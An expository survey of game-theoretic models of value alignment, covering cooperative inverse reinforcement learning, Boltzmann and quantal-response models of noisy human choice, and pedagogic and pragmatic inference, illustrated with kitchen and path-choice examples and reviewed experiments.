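# Game-theoretic models of value alignment with boundedly rational human partners

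## A game in which only the human knows the goal

Value alignment is the problem of getting an artificial agent to act on the goals its users actually have. One line of research approaches it through game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A person and a machine play a cooperative game in which they share one score, but only the person knows what earns it. In the early version of the model, the person has perfect judgement. Later versions draw on cognitive science and treat the person as boundedly rational, meaning that she makes mistakes and has a limited ability to think ahead.

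*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a kitchen task called ChefWorld. A cook wants either soup or salad but cannot or will not tell her robot which. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs chopped spinach, while soup needs the tomatoes puréed and no spinach. The cook and robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, so she cannot finish either dish alone. The pair scores only if they make the dish she wants. The robot learns very little when she starts chopping tomatoes, because both dishes need them.

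### The parts of the game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this situation its standard formal definition. The game shares the paper's title, shortened to CIRL, though much of the later literature calls it an assistance game. It is the tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where the superscripts H and R denote the human and the robot.

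| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | 18 combinations of spinach, tomatoes and bread, each absent or at some stage of preparation |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | chop, slice or wait for both; purée and toast for the robot only |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | the probability of the next state, given the present one and both actions | chopping turns absent tomatoes into chopped ones |
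| Θ | the possible objectives θ | soup, salad |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward both players receive, which depends on θ | a reward for the intended dish, nothing for the other |
| P₀(s, θ) | the prior: starting probabilities for the state and the objective | an empty counter, and some odds on soup against salad |
| γ | the discount, between 0 and 1 | below 1, a dish finished sooner is worth more |

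The game begins with a draw of the starting state and the objective θ from the prior P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players act and receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. In the 2016 version, they act simultaneously and then observe each other's action. In other versions, one player sees the other's move before acting, which changes the calculations, though the human is still the only one who knows the objective.

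A strategy, or policy, is a rule for choosing actions. The human's rule can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far; the robot's can depend only on what has happened. A pair of policies has the value

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

the discounted sum of rewards the pair can expect, averaged over the prior and over chance events along the way.

An assistance game is a common-payoff game because both players receive the same reward. In the related principal-agent problem from economics, an employer tries to design pay so that an employee with his own desires will do what the employer wants. The robot in an assistance game has no desires of its own, so whatever goes wrong comes from what it does not know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone writing either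 behaviour into the rules.

### Reading a goal from behaviour

The robot keeps track of what it knows as a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible objective. After each human action it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ) · b(θ).

To update the probability of each objective, the robot multiplies the old probability by the chance that a human with that objective would have acted as the human did, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

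To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 on soup and only watches. It assumes a cook picks at random among the useful steps still open to her. A salad cook has three (spinach, tomatoes, bread) and a soup cook has two (tomatoes, bread). The cook chops tomatoes, which has probability 1/2 under soup and 1/3 under salad, so the probability of soup rises to about 0.27. Then she slices the bread, which has probability 1 under soup and 1/2 under salad, and the probability of soup rises to 0.43. She has now done everything she can for her soup, but the robot still gives salad the higher probability.

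That update depends on πᴴ, the robot's model of how objectives lead to actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for learning goals from behaviour, supplies such a model by assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. It starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward.

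Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. The first is that a robot that watches a person make coffee and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the robot's goal to maximise the person's reward, which it learns about by observing her. The second flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. A good teacher would point out where the spare beans are and what to do when someone has left the pot on the hot plate, and the standard technique does not allow for such behaviour.

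### Best responses and best pairs

Working out what the human should do instead requires two concepts that are easily confused, best response and equilibrium. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the other player. Two strategies are in equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

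In a common-payoff game, the best pair of strategies is always an equilibrium, because if either player could gain by switching, the shared score would rise and the pair would not have been the best. But an equilibrium is not always the best pair. Suppose soup and salad are equally likely, and after the cook's opening move the robot must commit to puréeing the tomatoes or chopping spinach. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, so she can start with either without any loss. If she always starts with the tomatoes and the robot always purées, they make the right dish half the time. This is an equilibrium because neither can improve the result by switching alone. The robot would ignore a different opening move, and it can't learn which dish she wants from a move that is always the same. If she instead starts with tomatoes for soup and bread for salad, and the robot acts accordingly, they succeed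 every time. This is also an equilibrium, as is the reverse code, and no pair of strategies can do better.

### Hidden goals before 2016

The idea of a helper who must guess the goal predates this game. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defined the hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the hidden-goal version, a user picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open, and an assistant sees everything except that goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the user's total reward. An earlier conference paper of the same title by Fern and colleagues had already treated the user's goal as the unobserved part of the state, and *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*,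 by Fern and Tadepalli, introduced the "hidden-goal" name.

Twelve computer science graduate students also tested the assistant by preparing dishes in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, while it opened shelves, fetched ingredients, mixed and heated. When the assistant used the better of two simple decision rules, the students took 1,175 actions, compared with 3,188 for the shortest unassisted route to the same dishes. With the other rule, they took 1,458 actions, compared with 3,175 unassisted. In a second game, the assistant opened doors for a player fetching wood, food or gold, and saved a little over half of the player's actions even though it had to guess the goal. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent.

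The user in this model is a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the state and the goal. Fern and colleagues note that the rule "need not be optimal in any sense", which makes their user in one way more realistic than the perfect human of the 2016 game. But a fixed rule does not react to what the assistant has understood, so the user is in effect part of the assistant's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the user a player, which they saw as the crucial step because only a player can have a reason to teach. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit both groups with introducing assistance games.

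### Why the expert's demonstration is not the best one

The central argument of the 2016 paper concerns apprenticeship, where a human demonstrates a task and the robot later works by itself. Much of robotics assumed that the demonstrator should simply do the task as well as she can. A human who does this without considering what the robot will infer is a literal human. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal when it interprets her actions, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the literal robot's strategy is the best response to the literal human, but that her strategy need not be the best response to the robot.

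In the counterexample, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at the start.

A literal human makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, two paperclips whenever it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. A robot that knows this and sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Because it will get no more evidence, its best policy is to act as if θ were 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

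A human with θ = 0.49 values staples at 0.51 and paperclips at 0.49, so she is nearly indifferent. If she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the 92 staples are worth 46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 in her own round, but the robot responds with a mixed batch that brings the total value to 51. She should therefore make one of each, as should any human with θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot's best replies don't change, so the new pair of strategies is in equilibrium.

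The gain is large for her but small on average. Over all values of θ, the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3, because most people in this example have preferences strong enough that the literal demonstration already gets them the right batch. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but it gives no reason to think the loss is usually large.

For a sense of the size of the effect in a richer task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a simulation. A human steers a robot around a grid for half of the available time, then the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward of a square depends on its distance from a few landmarks, each with a weight (positive or negative) that only the human knows. The literal demonstrator maximises her reward along the way. The instructive one picks the path τ that maximises

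φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

φ(τ) summarizes how close the path τ comes to each landmark, φ_θ is the average summary the robot expects from someone with objective θ, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to match that average more closely. In the illustrated example, the literal demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. The instructive demonstrator visits both good areas.

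The paper's simulations compared demonstrations chosen to teach the robot with demonstrations that simply pursue the objective, using 500 randomly drawn objectives, with 3 landmarks and again with 10. The teaching demonstrations did better on all three measures, including regret, which is the reward lost because the robot acts on its estimate instead of the true objective. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human's behaviour to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot tell apart the many objectives that predict the same path. No people took part, and the simulated teacher was given the robot's learning rule. The paper's forecast that experienced users will drift towards instructive demonstrations is an inference from incentives.

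A literal robot sometimes leaves the human no way to get what she wants, even though she knows exactly what that is. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. From a certain half-built stack, placing a block on the side is the only efficient next move towards the first shape, while placing it on the side or on top is equally efficient for the second. Suppose the human wants the first shape and places a block on the side. If the robot takes her for a perfect but literal builder, the probability it assigns to the first shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b), which is still below one half for any b below 1/3. The robot then finishes the second shape, as it also does if she places her block on top.

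### Two assumptions about the human

The best pair of strategies avoids such traps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it can be found by solving a single-agent planning problem, in which neither player's choices need to depend on anything beyond θ, the state of the world and the robot's belief. Solving this problem still takes a lot of computation. The method also relies on two conditions that Fisac and colleagues call "nontrivial assumptions" when one of the players is a person.

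One assumption is that the human is perfectly rational. She never makes a mistake, and she always knows the robot's current belief, because her best action depends on it. But real cooks make mistakes. If the robot is certain that a soup cook would never chop spinach, one absent-minded chop sets the probability of soup to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. The robot can recover if its model of the human includes some noise, as in Boltzmann choice, where better actions are exponentially more likely but no action is impossible. The human also can't observe the robot's belief and can only estimate it from what the robot does. Modeling this leads to an infinite regress, in which she needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about hers, and so on.

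The other assumption is that the players coordinate before the game starts. The optimal pair of strategies is the best they can do if they agree on both before the human learns θ. The calculation treats both players as if someone could program them, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the human and the assistant can, up to a point, learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly. It gives a learning algorithm for each, and in the long run the two together earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. But the guarantee holds only if the human follows her algorithm too, which involves working out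 good strategies for both players. A cook who has never met the robot may reach for the bread first because it is nearest, and a robot expecting the code from the two-dish example would take this to mean salad even if she wanted the other dish.

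## How imperfect human choices are modelled

A cook may reach for the nearest bread without working out the best first move, as most people would. In the 1950s Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the behaviour of people with limited cognitive abilities. He wanted theories of choice to respect "the access to information and the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts his observation that perfect play in chess would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He proposed satisficing as an alternative, in which a person goes through the options until one is good enough.

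People choose imperfectly in several ways, which differ in how they affect what a robot can learn by watching. Random error varies from one occasion to the next. A cook who occasionally picks up the wrong vegetable will mostly pick up the right one, so a robot that watches for long enough can still find out what she wants. Systematic bias pushes choices the same way every time. One example is loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and a 2024 meta-analysis cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy put the average at 1.97. A robot whose model omits the bias will attribute the pattern to the person's objective, however long it watches. A person with limited planning looks only a few steps ahead, so she may do well in a short task and badly in a long one. Level-k reasoning, in which a person thinks a fixed number of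 steps about the other player, similarly limits strategic thought.

Boltzmann choice, the usual model of the human in this field, treats human errors as random. It can represent bias and short-sighted planning only as extra noise.

### From Luce's rule to Boltzmann choice

The model descends from a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option o has a positive desirability v(o), and a person chooses it with probability

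P(o) = v(o) / Σₒ′ v(o′).

If a modelled person finds tea twice as desirable as coffee, they pick tea twice as often. Adding juice to the menu doesn't change that ratio, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Boltzmann choice is the version in which desirability grows exponentially with value:

P(a | s; θ) = exp(βQ(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′; θ)).

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the human can expect if she takes action a in state s and her objective is θ. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely her choices follow that value. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β goes to infinity the probability that she picks the best action approaches 1. When two options differ in value by one unit, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−β).

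| β | Probability of the better option | Probability of the worse option | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 148 to 1 |

Larger mistakes are less likely than smaller ones. At β = 2, the cook has a 12 per cent chance of choosing the worse option when it is one unit worse and a 2 per cent chance when it is two units worse. A model in which the cook errs one time in ten, however large the mistake, would not capture this difference.

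*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form of Boltzmann rationality from fairly simple assumptions. Suppose that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference d in their values, through some function ψ(d), and that better actions are always more likely. With three actions, the odds of the first against the third must equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third. So ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the value differences in the last two comparisons, and the only increasing functions with this property are the exponentials e^(βd). This argument requires at least three actions, because with only two, many other functions also satisfy the assumptions.

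Pitis offers these assumptions as a standard for designing agents, so the derivation isn't evidence about how people choose. A result he cites from Yellott (1977) is closer to psychology. It concerns a person who misjudges the value of each option by an independent random error and then picks the one that looks best. If the errors all come from the same distribution and there are at least three options, her choices satisfy Luce's independence property only if that distribution is the Gumbel, a skewed bell curve. Her choices then follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. Errors with another distribution are just as easy to imagine, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that Boltzmann choice is only one of several plausible models of noisy choice.

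### How a choice becomes evidence

When the robot updates its belief, the Boltzmann formula supplies the likelihood of the human's action under each objective.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the cook wants soup. She has two actions, one better by one unit if she wants soup and the other better by one unit if she wants salad. If she takes the soup action, the robot multiplies its odds on soup by e^β. The probability of soup then rises to 0.29 if the robot assumes β = 0.5, to 0.40 at β = 1, to 0.65 at β = 2 and to 0.97 at β = 5. At β = 0.5, she would have to take the soup action three times in a row before the robot assigned soup a higher probability than salad.

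The robot therefore learns slowly if it assumes a low β and reacts sharply to each choice if it assumes a high one. If it assumes β = 5, a single slip by the cook moves the odds by a factor of 148 in the wrong direction, though one correct choice of the same kind restores them.

In simulations by Fisac and colleagues with four possible recipes, the human and the robot cooked the right one 29 per cent of the time when β was 1, 70 per cent at 2.5 and 97 per cent at 5. Guessing would give 25 per cent. A noisier cook gives the robot weaker evidence and also makes more mistakes in her own share of the cooking, and the simulation does not separate these two causes of the low score at β = 1.

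Developers of language models use a similar likelihood in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and the developer fits a reward function r to their answers by assuming that a person prefers the first output with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) states that the standard approach fixes one β for all the feedback, and proposes varying it so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. This can reduce the effect of the bias, but as long as β is positive, even a heavily discounted comparison pulls the estimate towards the answer the person gave. The choices alone also cannot determine β, because they depend only on the product of β and the scale of the rewards.

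### When both players make mistakes

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other player does, and the other player may be noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the choice model to this case. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses noisily according to expected value, and each correctly anticipates how noisy the others are. In the common logit form, player i chooses action a with probability

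Pᵢ(a) = exp(βūᵢ(a; P₋ᵢ)) / Σₐ′ exp(βūᵢ(a′; P₋ᵢ)),

where ūᵢ(a; P₋ᵢ) is the expected payoff of a when the other players choose with probabilities P₋ᵢ. Their probabilities depend in turn on player i's, so an equilibrium is a set of probabilities that reproduces itself when everyone responds to it. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that one always exists. As the noise in the logit form shrinks to zero, it approaches an ordinary equilibrium of exact best responses.

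In the assistance game of Fisac and colleagues, only the human is noisy. She follows Boltzmann choice, and the robot picks the action with the highest expected value given its belief and her noise. An invented example shows how her choices change if her partner is noisy too. A cook and a helper simultaneously choose whether to work on a stew or a pie. They score 3 if both choose the stew, 1 if both choose the pie and nothing if they choose differently. The cook has β = 0.5. An exact helper always chooses the stew, so the stew is worth 3 to her and the pie nothing, and she chooses the stew 82 per cent of the time. If the helper is as noisy as she is, her advantage from choosing the stew falls from 3 to about 1.9, and in the quantal response equilibrium each of them chooses it only 72 per cent of the time. They both choose the stew 52 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent with the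 exact helper. Although her β is unchanged, she makes more mistakes with the noisy helper because a mistake lowers her expected score by less.

In games with many turns, a player's own future errors also matter. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) adapts quantal response equilibrium to such games by treating each decision point as if a separate player controlled it. Similarly, the human in Fisac and colleagues' model allows for the mistakes she may make later when she values an action.

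### Two copies of one option

Luce's independence property can distort the predicted probabilities when options are similar. Suppose a person can walk round an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the two routes are equally good. Boltzmann choice gives each a probability of 1/2. If the model lists the right-hand route twice, each of the three options gets a probability of 1/3, so the predicted chance that she goes right rises from 1/2 to 2/3, though neither she nor the path has changed. No value of β prevents this, because the options are equally good. Economists know the problem from the example of a commuter choosing between a car and a red bus, who should not become less likely to drive because the company paints half its buses blue. In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, and those ten together get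 91 per cent of the probability.

The robot also learns too little from behaviour that has many near-copies and too much from behaviour that has few. Suppose β is 1 and two objectives are equally likely at first, one making going right better by one unit and the other making going left better by one unit. With one route on each side, seeing the person go right raises the probability of the first objective to 0.73, and seeing her go left raises that of the second by the same amount. With ten copies of the route on the right, seeing her take one of them raises the probability of the first objective only to 0.55, while seeing her go left raises that of the second to 0.86.

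Robot arms meet this problem all the time, since any movement has countless neighbours that differ from it by a hair. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for it by dividing the weight of each path ξ by its similarity to all the available paths:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′).

R(ξ) is the reward of the path, and s is a similarity score that falls along a bell curve as the difference between two paths' features (such as their distance from a table) increases. In the example with two copies, if s is 1 for identical paths and 0 for paths on opposite sides, each right-hand copy has its weight halved, the left-hand path keeps its full weight, and the probability of going right returns to 1/2.

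In a test of the corrected formula, people recruited online chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. In the group that saw one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group, of 37 people, saw the same left-hand path and three similar ones on the right. Boltzmann choice predicts that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and the corrected formula predicts 47.5 per cent. In fact 41 per cent did, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected formula's. With so few people, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so the result is much stronger evidence against Boltzmann choice than for the corrected formula.

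The correction has a mixed record for inference. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, the robot inferred objectives best with whichever of the two models had generated the behaviour. They then had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and checked how much the robot's inferences depended on which alternative paths it sampled. The corrected model was steadier in at least one of the three tasks when given one person's demonstration and a small sample of alternatives, but Boltzmann choice was steadier when they pooled all twelve demonstrations. The correction also needs someone to specify the features that make two paths similar. Nested logit, the older remedy that Pitis discusses, models the person as choosing a group of similar options and then an option within it, so someone has to define the groups instead.

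### How well the model describes people

The best evidence for noisy choice comes from laboratory experiments in economics. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) lists auctions, bargaining and coordination games in which quantal response equilibrium, a model of noisy choice, fits behaviour that exact best responses cannot explain. More recent evidence comes from the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share or pass. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) starts from a model in which players differ in how many steps they reason about each other, and finds that adding noisy choice significantly improves the fit in every class of game it examines.

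But a good fit can be weak evidence for a model. Haile and colleagues prove that quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of behaviour in a one-shot game if the researcher may choose a separate error distribution for each action. Suppose one action is worse than another by one unit, and a player overrates it by 1.5 units nine times in ten and underrates it by 13.5 units the tenth time. Her errors average zero, but she picks the worse action 90 per cent of the time. The theorem does not cover the logit form, which requires the same error distribution for every action and so cannot match every pattern. In one set of asymmetric games, the logit form could not fit the data with a single β for both players, and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber proposed giving each player a separate β. The chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* defends the wider theory by showing that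 four modest axioms about noisy choice rule out a good deal of behaviour without a specific formula.

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) compares the logit form with a variant in which players' choices can be correlated, using human data from twelve laboratory games. The results suggest that the logit form predicts choices closely but that the variant does better. On an error measure where zero is a perfect prediction, the logit form averages 0.0093 and the variant 0.0040, and the variant fits best in nine of the games. The variant is also the most flexible of the three versions the paper tests, which probably explains some of its lead.

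The model does worse in direct tests of Luce's independence property. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, asked people which food in a set most resembled a target food. They designed one group of questions to provoke violations and generated the other at random from the same hundred foods. Both groups showed significant violations of about the same size. A mixture of people with different tastes can produce the same pattern even if each person's choices satisfy independence, but a further test found no sign of such a mixture. People judging resemblance are not pursuing a goal, so the size of the effect may not carry over to choices in a kitchen. Still, the results suggest that violations are not confined to questions designed to provoke them.

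The attraction effect is harder to correct for than duplicate options. Adding an option that is similar to x but plainly worse can make people choose x more often. As *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) explains, no model that adds random errors to fixed values can produce this effect, because a new option in such a model can only take probability from the old ones. Boltzmann choice is one of these models. The correction by Bobu and colleagues doesn't help, because it lowers the weight of x when a similar option is added. *DeepHalo* (2026) lets the value of each option depend on which others are present. This can describe such effects, but a robot that used it would have to work out which part of an option's apparent value came from the person's objective and which from the menu.

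It is also hard to tell from choices alone whether a person's choices are noisy at all. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) examines people whose choices approximately fit the maximisation of a stable preference but exactly fit some simpler rule of thumb. They could be maximisers who make mistakes, or they could be following the rule, and according to the paper there is little hope of determining definitively which.

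When experimenters know the right answer, they can check whether people's errors are systematic. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses experiments in which people saw a few balls and judged which of two containers they came from. It firmly rejects the hypothesis that everyone follows Bayes' rule with some random error. Across one pair of experiments, between 32 and 77 per cent of people fit that description. In a small online experiment, nobody did. There, 62 per cent gave too much weight to the starting odds and the rest gave too much to the balls. The human in an assistance game has to make a similar judgement about what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues model her errors in that judgement as noise in her choices. But if she clings to her first impression of the robot's beliefs, she will keep underestimating how much it has learned and explaining what it already knows.

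## Teaching through actions and reading actions as teaching

Several years before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the assistance game, cognitive scientists had a mathematical theory of how people teach by example. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) begins with the question of where a learner's examples come from. Most models of learning assume that they arrive more or less at random. For example, someone teaching the word "cat" in this way might point at random objects and say whether each is a cat, or point only at cats but choose among them at random. A the teacher in the paper's theory instead picks the examples that will help most, and a learner who knows this can infer more from them.

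*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with the concept of even numbers. A random draw is as likely to produce {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}, but a learner who saw only twos would probably think the concept was the number 2. A good example has to fit the right concept and rule out the others.

Shafto and colleagues express this in two equations, one for the teacher and one for the learner:

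P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h).

Here h is the hypothesis the teacher wants to convey, d is the example she gives, and P(h) is the learner's starting probability for h. The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe h, and α sets how strongly she favours them. At α = 0 she picks among the true examples with equal probability, at α = 1 she picks examples in proportion to the belief in h they would produce, and as α goes to infinity she uses only the examples that would produce the strongest belief. This is Luce's rule again, with the learner's belief in place of desirability. The learner applies Bayes' rule, assuming the examples come from such a teacher.

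Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so Shafto and colleagues solve them in rounds. They start with a learner who expects random examples, work out which examples a teacher would choose for that learner, then work out what a learner would infer from that teacher's choices, and repeat until the results stop changing. The equations can have several solutions, and the starting assumption determines which one the rounds reach. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's teaching and learning should resemble the result, not that people go through these rounds in their heads.

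One experiment tested the theory with a rectangle game. Eighteen students saw 30 rectangles and clicked two points for each, to help a learner find it. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. The theory predicts that a teacher giving two inside points will choose opposite corners. A learner who expects corners will draw the tightest rectangle around the points, and a teacher who expects such a learner will click on corners. After an adjustment for area, 87 per cent of the inside points were in the corners, and 97 per cent of the outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. Students who were shown points and believed that a teacher had chosen them also tended to draw rectangles with those points in the corners. Neither the teachers nor the learners had a real partner, so the experiment tested how people choose and interpret examples but not whether pairs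 of people succeed.

### The same reasoning in language

If a friend says that he ate some of the pizza in the fridge, you assume that some is left, although his sentence would also be true if he had eaten it all. Linguists call such inferences pragmatic. The rational speech act model, which Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested on simple tasks, explains them with a literal listener L₀, a speaker S₁ and a pragmatic listener L₁:

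L₀(o | w) ∝ 1 if word w is true of object o, and 0 otherwise

S₁(w | o) ∝ L₀(o | w)^α

L₁(o | w) ∝ S₁(w | o) · P(o).

The full model also lets the speaker avoid words that take more effort to say. A simple example ignores effort and sets α to 1. The speaker uses one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, all equally likely. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 1/2 each. But "circle" fits only the blue circle, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so a speaker who means the blue square says each half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares 1/2 with 1/3 and gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

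Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online. Of these, 206 played the speaker and 263 the listener. Frank and Goodman used the answers of the other 276 to estimate P(o), how much each object stood out by itself. The model's predictions were close to people's judgements. The model needs only one exchange of perspectives, whereas Shafto and colleagues repeat the exchange until the results stop changing.

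### Grass and pavement

Actions can carry this kind of meaning too, because a purposeful action is evidence about its purpose even when nobody means it as a signal. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a robot watches a person walk and has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. The robot already knows that pavement is always fine. A literal human uses grass and pavement equally often if grass is allowed, and only pavement if it isn't.

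Suppose the robot initially gives the two possibilities equal probability. If it sees her on the grass, its belief that grass is allowed rises to 1. If it sees her on the pavement, a literal robot compares the chance of pavement if grass is allowed (1/2) with the chance if it is not (1), and that belief falls to 1/3.

A pedagogic human considers what her actions will teach the robot. When grass is allowed, the robot would believe so with probability 1 if she walked on grass and 1/3 if she walked on pavement. If she chooses in proportion to these beliefs, she walks on grass with probability 3/4 and on pavement with probability 1/4. A pragmatic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic, so it expects her to choose pavement with probability 1/4 if grass is allowed and 1 if it is not. When it sees her on pavement, its belief that grass is allowed is therefore 1/5 instead of 1/3. Repeating this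 reasoning lowers that belief more.

| Round | Chance that she uses pavement when grass is allowed | Robot's belief that grass is allowed after it sees pavement | Average probability the robot gives to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (literal) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| 50 | 1/100 | 1/101 | 100/101 |
| k | 1/(2k) | 1/(2k + 1) | 2k/(2k + 1) |

In the limit, walking on the grass means "allowed" and walking on the pavement means "forbidden", though the human and the robot never agreed on a code. Convergence is slow, and the average probability in the last column passes 99 per cent only in round 50. It is much faster if the human is a more determined teacher. With α = 2, for example, the second-round belief after pavement is 1/11 instead of 1/5. In Milli and Dragan's version of the example, the pedagogic human always walks on the grass when it is allowed,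 so a pragmatic robot that sees her on the pavement immediately concludes that grass is forbidden.

### When the rounds converge

The rounds don't always end in a perfect code. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, worked out when they do for teachers with α = 1. They write the starting probabilities as a table with a row for each example and a column for each hypothesis. If all hypotheses are equally likely at the start and the teacher has no prior preference among examples, the learner's step rescales each row to sum to one, and the teacher's step does the same to each column. The mathematicians Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp studied this procedure in 1967. Yang and colleagues score the result with a cooperative index, the average probability that the learner infers what the teacher meant:

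CI = (1/n) Σ P_learner(h | d) · P_teacher(d | h),

where n is the number of hypotheses, the sum runs over every pair of example and hypothesis, and the probabilities are those in the limit.

For a table with as many examples as hypotheses, the rounds converge to one shared table if every hypothesis can be matched with a different example that can occur under it. The index reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when only one such matching exists. The grass example meets this condition because a literal human never walks on forbidden grass, so grass must be matched with "allowed" and pavement with "forbidden".

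A simplified version of another of their examples separates the teacher's contribution from the learner's. The learner has to find a number that is 1, 2 or 3, and the teacher can say "at most 1", "at most 2" or "at most 3". A literal learner who hears "at most 3" gives each number a probability of 1/3. Even if the teacher always picks the best clue for this learner, the average probability of a correct inference is only 61 per cent. If the teacher and learner reason about each other, the learner takes "at most 3" to mean 3, because the teacher would have said something else for 1 or 2. The average then rises to 100 per cent.

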